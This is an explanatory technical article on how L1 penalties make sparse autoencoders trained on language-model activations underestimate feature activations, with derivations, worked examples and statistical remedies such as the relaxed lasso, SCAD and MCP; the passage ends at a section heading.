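# Activation shrinkage from L1 sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

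## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret. It reconstructs each activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of the larger model produces for one token of text, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Many SAEs keep the number of directions small with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the total of the weights. The penalty also makes the remaining nonzero weights too small, an effect called shrinkage or feature suppression.

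L1-trained SAEs came into wide use in 2023, and researchers developed several later designs largely to avoid their bias. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that L1 SAEs now serve mainly as a baseline. They warn that a new design may outperform this baseline partly because the L1 penalty shrinks activations, and not because the new design learns better directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic-data benchmark, still includes L1 SAEs among its comparison methods.

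### Why researchers decompose activations

Neurons, the individual coordinates of a layer, are often hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious unit to study in a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic script. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

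A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular. One active feature then looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear unit can filter out small amounts of noise.

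Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when features do not outnumber them, so such responses alone do not prove superposition. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition of activations would be useful even if the hypothesis were false.

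Finding such a decomposition is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. When there are more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, there are more unknown weights than equations, and infinitely many combinations can rebuild the same vector. The problem is solvable only if most weights are required to be zero, and even then the exact version is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms before settling on an autoencoder, which could handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model could not recover from its activations. An autoencoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should have about the same power.

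### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. The SAE has one hidden layer of $M$ units, called latents, with $M$ usually several times larger than $n$. The encoder gives every latent an activation:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so no activation is negative, and in a well-trained SAE nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then adds up one vector per active latent:

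$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, the $i$-th column of the decoder matrix, is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The activation $f_i$ sets how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction. A latent is a part of the autoencoder that researchers hope has captured a feature, which is a property of the language model.

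Training adjusts the matrices and the biases $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The sparse autoencoder's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latent activations, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is just the sum of the activations because none are negative. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

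In 2023 two groups published SAEs of this kind for language models, both following earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and used a single matrix for both encoding and decoding. In October, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They used separate encoder and decoder weights because they found that latents with similar decoder directions learned encoder weights that tilt away from each other, which reduces crosstalk.

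Values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable across papers. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for one set of dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues used 0.004 for their largest, and Anthropic, where Bricken and colleagues worked, was recommending 5 by April 2024. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the loss is calculated. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the coordinates of the vector but summed the penalty over latents. The scale of the data also matters. Doubling every activation vector and every latent's activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the error. Anthropic's later recipe corrects for this by rescaling the activation vectors in each dataset to a standard average length before training.

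### Why L1 stands in for a count

Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, known as L0, small. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts each parameter according to how the loss would change if that parameter moved by a tiny amount. But lowering a latent's activation from 3.0 to 2.9 doesn't change the number of active latents. The derivative of L0 with respect to the activation is zero except at the point where the latent switches on or off, where L0 jumps and has no derivative. Gradient descent therefore cannot minimise L0 directly.

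The derivative of the L1 penalty with respect to every active latent is $\lambda$, whatever the size of the activation. The penalty therefore pushes an activation down as strongly at 0.1 as at 10, and it can push a latent that barely helps the reconstruction all the way to zero. A penalty on squared activations would weaken as the activation fell, leaving many latents small but still on. Cunningham and colleagues could also cite, as precedent, theory and experiments in which reconstruction with an L1 penalty recovers the true directions behind data made from sparse combinations of them.

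L1 still differs from L0 because it depends on the size of the activations, not just on how many are nonzero. Two latents with activations of 1 and 3 incur an L1 penalty of $4\lambda$, and two with activations of 3 and 9 incur $12\lambda$, though L0 is two in both cases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, calls L1 an imperfect approximation of L0 for this reason among others, and proposes fixing the number of active latents directly.

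### The scale loophole

The L1 penalty in the loss above can be made arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction or which latents are active. Latent $i$ affects the reconstruction only through the product $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. Halving the latent's encoder weights and bias halves its activation, and doubling the length of its decoder direction then keeps the product the same, but the penalty on that latent is halved. Using a factor of a thousand instead of two nearly eliminates the penalty. An SAE trained with this loss could therefore keep many latents active, each with a tiny activation and a very long decoder direction, and incur almost no penalty.

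Both 2023 papers closed this loophole by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Bricken and colleagues first reset the lengths after each training step. However, the Adam optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and those averages included changes in length that the reset then undid. They lowered the loss slightly by removing the part of the gradient that points along each decoder direction before taking the step.

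The other repair leaves the lengths free and puts them into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

Halving $f_i$ and doubling $\mathbf{d}_i$ now leaves the penalty unchanged as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) introduced this version in April, and the team judged it the most important change to its training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) calls it reparameterisation-invariant L1. To convert the trained SAE to the older convention without changing its reconstructions, one multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder direction, then divides the direction by that length.

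In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the weighted penalty to train SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. They defined a latent's activation as $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ rather than $f_i$. This choice affects numerical comparisons across SAEs, and in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to record how they normalised the decoder.

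Neither repair reduces shrinkage. If anything, they make it easier to see, because once the penalty falls on the true size of each latent's contribution, an SAE can lower the penalty only by switching latents off or making real contributions smaller. Anthropic's April 2024 update, which introduced the weighted penalty, listed shrinkage among the things still to improve.

### L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered

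Take an activation vector with four entries, $\mathbf{x} = (11, -2, 3, 1)$, and an SAE with eight latents and zero decoder bias. Suppose three latents fire:

| Latent | Activation | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| B | 10 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | (8, −6, 0, 0) |
| C | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |

The contributions add up to $(11, -2, 3, 0)$, which differs from the input only in the last entry. For this input, L0 is 3, the squared reconstruction error is 1, and the feature activations sum to 18, so the loss with $\lambda = 1$ is $1 + 18 = 19$. To evaluate a whole SAE, researchers average L0 and the error over a dataset. They often divide the error by the variance of the input activations, so that 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean.

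A small error can still do damage if it falls on something the language model relies on. Loss recovered tests for that. Researchers run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure its cross-entropy loss, the usual score for next-token prediction (lower is better). They compare this with the loss of the untouched model and with the loss when zeros replace the activation:

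$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

If the model's loss is 3.0 with the layer untouched, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction and 5.0 with the layer set to zero, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss that zeroing adds. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for the dictionary they studied most closely, which had 4,096 latents, and 94.5% for one with 131,072. These percentages make the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a layer damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Bricken and colleagues themselves considered the figure an overestimate.

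Anthropic's results for the residual stream of a four-layer model show the trade-off between the measures. Each row is for an SAE with 131,072 latents.

| λ | L0 | Sum of activations | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

A single SAE is therefore weak evidence about a training method, and researchers usually compare whole curves of fidelity against L0. L0 can also be unstable. Anthropic describes cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Dividing the sum of activations in the table by L0 gives the average strength of an active latent, which rises with $\lambda$ from about 0.37 to about 1.4, probably because a harsher penalty removes the weak latents first. A high average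 activation therefore doesn't show that an SAE is free of shrinkage.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is the systematic underestimation of the activations of latents that fire. In the example with three latents, lowering the activations from 5, 10 and 3 to 4.5, 9.5 and 2.5 raises the squared error from 1 to 1.75 but reduces the sum of activations from 18 to 16.5, so the loss falls from 19 to 18.25. Training therefore favours the smaller activations even though they make the reconstruction worse. The same three latents remain active, so L0 is still 3. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, called the effect feature suppression and blamed it for part of the damage done when reconstructions replace a model's own activations. In one case from Cunningham and colleagues, this replacement raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are,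 from 25 to 40. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested the size of the bias by re-solving for an L1 SAE's activations while keeping its decoder and choice of active latents fixed. The best-fitting activations were nearly a quarter higher on average, and using them closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap.

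## Why an L1 penalty lowers the activations it keeps

In the example with three latents and λ = 1, lowering every activation by 0.5 reduced the loss more than any other change to those activations would have. The best amount to lower them by would still be 0.5 if they were a hundred times larger.

### One latent

Suppose one latent is active and its decoder direction has length one. Let $g$ be the true strength of the feature, meaning how much of that direction the activation vector contains, and let $a$ be the activation that the SAE assigns. Apart from any error that this latent cannot affect, the loss is

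$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0$$

At $a = g$ the squared error is at its minimum, so a very small cut adds almost nothing to it, while the penalty falls by λ for each unit of the cut. Some cut therefore always lowers the loss. As the gap widens, the error grows at a rate of $2(g-a)$, which matches the saving when the gap reaches λ/2. The best activation is

$$a = \max\!\left(g - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

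If $g$ is below λ/2, lowering the activation reduces the penalty more than it increases the error, all the way to zero, so the latent switches off. Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. A fixed penalty of λ for each active latent would instead lead to hard thresholding, where the latent keeps its full value $g$ if $g^2$ exceeds λ and is zero otherwise.

With λ = 1, soft thresholding gives these results:

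| True strength | Best activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the row with strength 1 to illustrate shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation it keeps, so weak features lose the largest share. This also changes the ratios between activations. A feature with a true strength of 2 is twice as strong as one with a strength of 1, but its activation is three times as large. Multiplying all the activations by one number cannot undo this, because it leaves their ratios unchanged.

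Wright and Sharkey derived the same rule for a loss that divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, $d$. If $c$ is the penalty coefficient, the loss for one latent is $(g-a)^2/d + ca$, and the best activation is

$$a = g - \frac{cd}{2}$$

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, with $c = 0.002$. The predicted cut to every activation is 0.002 × 512 / 2 = 0.512, slightly more than for λ = 1 in the table, even though the coefficient is much smaller. A feature with a strength below 0.512 would have an activation of zero. Bricken and colleagues also averaged the error over 512 dimensions, so their coefficient of 0.004 implies a cut of 1.024. The harm from such a cut depends on how strong the features are, which varies with the model, the layer and any rescaling of the data.

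### Several latents at once

When the active latents have perpendicular decoder directions, as in the three-latent example, the loss splits into separate one-latent problems and each activation falls by λ/2. In general the directions overlap, because an SAE has more latents than the activation vector has dimensions.

Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions of the active latents, and leave out the decoder bias. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each of these latents gives their activations:

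$$\mathbf{f} = (D^\top D)^{-1}\left(D^\top \mathbf{x} - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $D^\top D$ contains the dot product of every pair of active directions. With λ = 0 the formula is ordinary least squares, which finds the best reconstruction possible with these latents. The penalty subtracts $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(D^\top D)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ from the least-squares solution.

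*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) derives this formula for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The lasso usually allows negative coefficients. Tibshirani's loss also halves the squared error, so the formula there has λ in place of λ/2. The paper also shows that the solution is unique with probability one if the columns come from a continuous distribution, even when there are more columns than dimensions. A large dictionary therefore doesn't by itself make the best activations ambiguous.

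For two latents whose directions have cosine ρ, each activation falls by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2(1+\rho)}$$

Suppose λ = 1 and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If the true strengths are 2 and 1, the activation vector is (2.6, 0.8). The formula gives activations of 1.6875 and 0.6875, so each latent loses 0.3125 instead of the 0.5 it would lose if the directions were perpendicular. Each loses less because the two contributions point partly the same way, so lowering both increases the reconstruction error more than it would for perpendicular directions. If the cosine were −0.5, the contributions would partly cancel, lowering both would increase the error less, and each latent would lose 1.

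Small overlaps add up when many latents fire. If $k$ latents are active and every pair has cosine similarity $\rho$, the penalty lowers each activation by $\lambda / \big(2(1+(k-1)\rho)\big)$. With 50 active latents, a cosine similarity of just 0.02 roughly halves the reduction. The one-latent figure is a guide to the size of the reduction, but the actual amount depends on which other latents are active.

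With three latents, the penalty can raise one activation while it lowers the others. Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions and the third has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. The input contains only the first two features, each at strength 2. With λ = 1, the best activations are about 1.29, 1.29 and 0.36. The third latent fires although its feature is absent, because its direction can replace some of what the penalty removed from the other two while using less total activation. The total still falls, from 4 to about 2.93. For a fixed set of active latents with linearly independent directions, the total is always lower than under least squares, although individual activations may not be.

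The L1 penalty can change which latents are active as well as how strongly they fire. The classical guarantee that the lasso finds the right set of active latents holds only if inactive directions don't correlate too strongly with active ones. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that the large dictionaries used for language models inevitably violate this condition. In its experiments on Pythia-70M, SAEs with a plain L1 penalty needed large coefficients to suppress correlated latents, and activations shrank by up to about 25% when about 22 latents were active. Correlation between latents can reduce the shrinkage at a given penalty coefficient λ, but it can also force researchers to choose a larger λ.

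### How often a feature occurs

An SAE minimises the average loss over a dataset, so it might seem that a rare feature would suffer more than a common one. In the simplest model it doesn't. Suppose a feature has strength $g$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs and is absent from the rest, and its latent stays off when the feature is absent. The average loss is

$$p\left[(g-a)^2 + \lambda a\right]$$

The factor $p$ multiplies the error and the penalty equally, so it doesn't affect the best value of $a$. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens should lose λ/2, just like one that occurs on every tenth token. This argument assumes that features interfere with each other very little. Wright and Sharkey tested its predictions on Pythia-70M and found that frequency did matter.

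### One encoder for all inputs

The formulas above give the best activations for one input and a fixed dictionary. Sparse coding, the older approach, solves that problem separately for each input, usually by an iterative search. An SAE instead computes all the activations in one pass, using an encoder with the same weights and biases for every input. Chaudhry and colleagues describe SAE training as learning to approximate the lasso's solution in this way.

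A single latent can compute the soft-thresholding rule exactly. If its encoder weights equal the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ and its encoder bias is −λ/2, it outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \lambda/2)$. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) pointed out that a ReLU with an encoder bias is equivalent to a one-sided soft threshold.

The same recipe fails when latents overlap. In the example with cosine 0.6, it gives activations of 2.1 and 1.7 instead of the best values, 1.6875 and 0.6875, because each latent also picks up part of the other's contribution. The encoder can remove that interference by tilting its weights for the two latents away from each other, as Bricken and colleagues observed. But the best cut is still 0.3125 when both features are present and 0.5 when only one is, and a latent's single bias can't produce both.

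O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that some error of this kind is unavoidable when the data have more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. Even if the data contain enough information to recover every feature's value exactly, an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity cannot do so for all inputs. The linear layer's outputs can vary in only as many independent ways as the input has dimensions, which is too few for the encoder to produce every sparse combination of feature values.

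The theorem concerns errors in general, not a tendency to underestimate activations. O'Neill and colleagues also scored their encoders in synthetic experiments by correlation with the true activations, and multiplying all the activations by a constant does not change that correlation. Their results are therefore good evidence that a single-layer encoder is inaccurate, but they provide little evidence about shrinkage.

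The penalty also affects the decoder indirectly during training. At the activations that minimize the loss, the reconstruction error still has a dot product of λ/2 with the direction of every active latent. Gradient descent moves each decoder direction towards the error that remains when its latent fires. Each direction has a fixed length, so it can't grow to make up for the low activation, but it can rotate. When two latents with perpendicular directions fire together, the remaining error contains some of both directions, so each direction tilts towards the other. The SAE can then reconstruct their joint contribution with a smaller total activation, although both latents remain active.

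Rajamanoharan and colleagues found evidence that the penalty harms the learned directions. They designed an SAE that applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides whether a latent fires. Training involves an extra reconstruction made from the penalised values, and they normally prevent this reconstruction from changing the decoder. When they allowed it to, the SAE performed worse.

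In another experiment, they discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and used a stronger search algorithm to choose the activations. Decoders from SAEs trained with about 100 active latents reconstructed better than decoders from SAEs trained with about 10 at almost every sparsity level, even when the algorithm could use only 10 latents. A weaker penalty may have let the SAEs with 100 active latents learn better directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that many of those latents may instead have been barely active, so L0 overstated how dense the SAEs were.

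### A lowered encoder bias

Activations can also be too low because the encoder has to screen out false positives. Before the ReLU, a latent's value is usually high when its feature is present and low when it is absent, but interference from other features can make it positive when it should be zero. *Jumping Ahead* illustrates that if the encoder lowers its bias until most of these false positives fall below zero, the latent's correct activations fall by as much as the bias does.

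Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in which a feature is present on half of all inputs. The encoder's pre-activation is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A plain ReLU fires on half of the inputs where the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 1 reduces that share to about 16%, but an input whose pre-activation was 2 now has an activation of 1. Doubling the encoder weights and the lowered bias would bring that activation back to 2, but inputs whose pre-activations were originally 1.5 and 2.5 would have activations of 1 and 3. They offer the example for intuition and did not test it on a real model.

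An L1 penalty makes the problem worse by penalizing any increase in the encoder weights that would offset the lower bias. It also does little to remove weak false positives directly, since a mistaken activation of 0.1 adds only 0.1λ to the loss.

Autoencoders trained without an L1 penalty also learn low biases. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, found large negative biases in two kinds of autoencoder trained on small image patches. One learned to reconstruct images from corrupted copies, and the other had a penalty that made its hidden units less sensitive to small changes in the input. They explained the biases by the need for each hidden unit to both select the inputs it responds to and set the strength of its response.

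*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders learn Sparse Representation?* (2015) argues from theory that training needs an encoder bias to make units sparse, because under its assumptions a unit without one has an average input of zero. Konda and colleagues instead used a separate threshold to determine whether a unit is active, and had active units output their input without a bias. This let them train the autoencoder on reconstruction error alone.

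### Regression dilution

Noise in the input to a linear regression shrinks the fitted coefficient toward zero, an effect called regression dilution. The same problem arises in an SAE's encoder, which estimates a feature's strength from a measurement that also contains interference from other features.

Suppose a feature has strength 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the encoder's reading is the true strength plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the encoder can only multiply the reading by a constant, the constant that minimises the squared error is

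$$\frac{p}{p+\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the constant is 0.91 for a feature present on 10% of inputs and 0.5 for one present on 1%. The encoder responds less to the rare feature because noise makes up a larger share of its input. Wright and Sharkey proposed regression dilution as a way for frequency to affect activations, even though frequency does not appear in the simple model. A ReLU with a lowered bias would remove most of the noise in this example, so a real encoder should shrink activations less than these figures suggest, though the lower bias would introduce its own distortion.

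Removing the L1 term stops the subtraction of λ/2 but doesn't remove regression dilution, which depends only on noise and squared error. Biases can also remain lowered if the autoencoder still uses a ReLU both to screen out false positives and to set activation strength.

Tests on SAEs without an L1 penalty suggest that these other causes produce little shrinkage on average. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* applied its refitting test to a small TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no L1 penalty. The best-fitting activations differed from the SAE's own by only −0.05% on average, compared with nearly a quarter for the L1 SAE. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that refitting tended to raise activations in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones. Regression dilution could still be present despite an average near zero, because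 activations that are too low where a feature is present can cancel out false positives that should have been zero.

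## How statisticians correct the same bias in the lasso

With the decoder fixed, finding the best activations for one input is a regression problem. Regression approximates a vector of observations $\mathbf{y}$ by a weighted sum of predictors, which are the columns of a matrix $X$. The weights $\beta_j$ are called coefficients. In an SAE, the observations are the activation vector, the predictors are the decoder directions, and the coefficients are the latents' activations.

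Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave regression with an L1 limit on the coefficients its name. The lasso minimises

$$\|\mathbf{y} - X\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

When the predictors are orthogonal and have length one, the lasso soft-thresholds each least-squares coefficient by λ/2. It moves positive and negative coefficients toward zero by that amount, and sets a coefficient to zero if its absolute value is at most λ/2.

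### Why shrinking can help

Tibshirani intended the lasso to shrink coefficients. Least-squares coefficients have little bias but can have high variance, meaning that they would change a lot if the noise in the data were different. Shrinking them adds bias but reduces variance, which can lower the total error.

Suppose a least-squares coefficient equals the true value plus noise with standard deviation 1, so its expected squared error is 1. A lasso with λ = 2 moves it towards zero by 1. If the true value is zero, the expected squared error falls to about 0.15. If the true value is large, the expected squared error rises to 2, because the noise remains and the shrinkage makes the estimate too small by 1 on average.

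Tibshirani's simulations include one where the lasso did better than subset selection (least squares on a chosen subset of the predictors) and one where it did worse. The first had only 20 observations and eight predictors, three of which mattered. The median error was 2.79 for least squares, 2.44 for subset selection and 1.93 for the best-tuned lasso. In the second, a single predictor mattered and its coefficient was large. The error was 0.64 for subset selection and 0.89 for the lasso.

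In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) found the same pattern across a much larger set of simulations. The lasso generally predicted better than subset selection when the data were noisy, and worse when they had little noise. They also argued that noisy data are the usual case in statistics, where predictors often explain only about a fifth of the variance.

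### Refitting without the penalty

The simplest remedy uses the lasso only to choose predictors:

1. Run the lasso and note which coefficients are nonzero.
2. Discard their values.
3. Run ordinary least squares on the chosen predictors alone.

Meinshausen (2007) introduced a more flexible two-stage procedure, the relaxed lasso, which can remove part of the shrinkage instead of all of it. Hastie and colleagues use a simplified version that blends the two sets of coefficients:

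$$\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{relaxed}} = \phi\,\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{lasso}} + (1-\phi)\,\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\text{refit}}$$

Setting φ = 1 gives the lasso and φ = 0 gives the full refit. For the chosen predictors, φ multiplies the term that the penalty subtracts from the least-squares solution. This blend performed best overall in their simulations. It did about as well as the lasso on noisy data and about as well as subset selection on clean data.

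A full refit loses some of the lasso's protection against noise. In the one-coefficient example, it lowers the error for a large coefficient from 2 back to 1, but raises the error for a coefficient whose true value is zero from 0.15 to about 0.80. The error rises because noise sometimes pushes the estimate past the cutoff, and the refit then restores it to its full size.

The refit uses the predictors the lasso chose, and that choice is rarely perfect. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010) proved in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* that, as the amount of data grows, the refit's error still falls at least as fast as the lasso's, even if the lasso has missed some of the true predictors, because the ones it misses tend to have small coefficients. The refit's error falls strictly faster if the lasso has found all the true predictors and few others.

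False positives can be a bigger problem when the signal is strong. Belloni and Chernozhukov therefore also tested a version that drops the smallest lasso coefficients before refitting. It drops as many as it can while keeping at least half of the improvement in fit from a full refit. In their simulations with strong signals, this version did better than both the lasso and the plain refit.

Refitting can also correct a false positive that the penalty created. In the earlier example with three overlapping latents, the L1 penalty made the third fire at 0.36 although its feature was absent. Least squares on the same three directions gives activations of exactly 2, 2 and 0. That example has no noise, and real data would leave the third activation slightly off zero.

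### Penalising large coefficients less

Zou (2006), in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, kept the L1 penalty but gave each coefficient its own weight. The adaptive lasso starts from a preliminary estimate $\tilde\beta_j$ of each coefficient, for instance from least squares, and then minimises

$$\|\mathbf{y} - X\boldsymbol{\beta}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|\beta_j|}{|\tilde\beta_j|^{q}}, \qquad q > 0$$

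A coefficient with a large initial estimate therefore gets a small penalty. With perpendicular predictors, q = 1 and λ = 2, a least-squares coefficient of 8 falls by 0.125, compared with 1 under the ordinary lasso.

The weights are fixed before the second stage, so the problem remains convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. Ordinary lasso software can solve it. One multiplies each predictor by $|\tilde\beta_j|^q$, runs the lasso, and multiplies the resulting coefficients by the same factors. However, the method needs a preliminary estimate, and least squares has no unique solution when there are more predictors than observations. A preliminary estimate of exactly zero also makes the weight infinite, which excludes that predictor from the second stage.

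### Penalties that flatten

Another approach uses a penalty that stops growing once a coefficient is large. In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li (2001) wanted a penalty that leaves large coefficients nearly unbiased, sets small ones to zero, and makes the estimate change continuously with the data. L1 biases large coefficients, and a constant penalty for each nonzero coefficient makes the estimate discontinuous, so a tiny change in the data can make a coefficient jump from zero to its full value.

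Halving the whole loss and writing τ for λ/2 simplifies the formulas. For a single coefficient β with least-squares value $z$, the loss is then $\tfrac12(z-\beta)^2 + p(\beta)$, where $p$ is the penalty. At a nonzero minimum, the coefficient is too low by exactly $p'(\beta)$, the slope of the penalty at that point. L1 always subtracts τ because its slope is τ everywhere, and a penalty subtracts nothing where its slope is zero.

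Fan and Li's penalty, called SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), has this slope for positive β:

$$p'(\beta) = \begin{cases} \tau & \beta \le \tau \\[2pt] \dfrac{a\tau - \beta}{a-1} & \tau < \beta \le a\tau \\[4pt] 0 & \beta > a\tau \end{cases}$$

They recommended $a = 3.7$. The minimax concave penalty (MCP), which Zhang (2010), in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty*, introduced, starts to flatten immediately:

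$$p'(\beta) = \max\!\left(\tau - \frac{\beta}{a},\; 0\right)$$

The slope of MCP also reaches zero at $a\tau$. MCP approaches the L1 penalty as $a$ grows, and a fixed penalty per nonzero coefficient as $a$ approaches zero.

The table shows each method applied to four coefficients, with perpendicular predictors of length one and λ = 2, so that τ = 1. The adaptive lasso uses q = 1 with least squares as its preliminary estimate, SCAD uses $a = 3.7$, and MCP uses $a = 3$.

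| Least squares | Lasso | Refit | Adaptive lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 8 | 8 |

All five methods set the same coefficient to zero but treat the others differently. SCAD and MCP do not shrink the coefficient of 8, but SCAD shrinks the coefficient of 1.5 as much as the lasso does. Only the refit restores the weaker coefficients completely, but its estimates jump from 0 to 1.01 when the least-squares value rises from 0.99 to 1.01.

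Flattening penalties are also harder to optimize, because they are not convex and the loss can have several local minima. Zhang chose the shape of MCP to limit this problem. Among penalties that start with slope τ and are flat beyond $a\tau$, MCP has the smallest maximum concavity. The loss restricted to a small group of predictors is still convex if those predictors are not too strongly correlated.

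Correcting the bias can also improve which predictors the method selects, because irrelevant predictors can pick up the signal that shrinkage leaves unexplained. Zhang simulated 300 observations of 200 correlated predictors and counted how often each method selected exactly the right ones at a standard penalty level.

| True predictors | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 71% | 77% |
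| 20 | 9% | 62% | 87% |
| 40 | 0% | 27% | 81% |

With 40 true predictors, the lasso's best rate of correct selection was 1% even after tuning λ, compared with 83% for MCP.

### Adding back what the penalty removed

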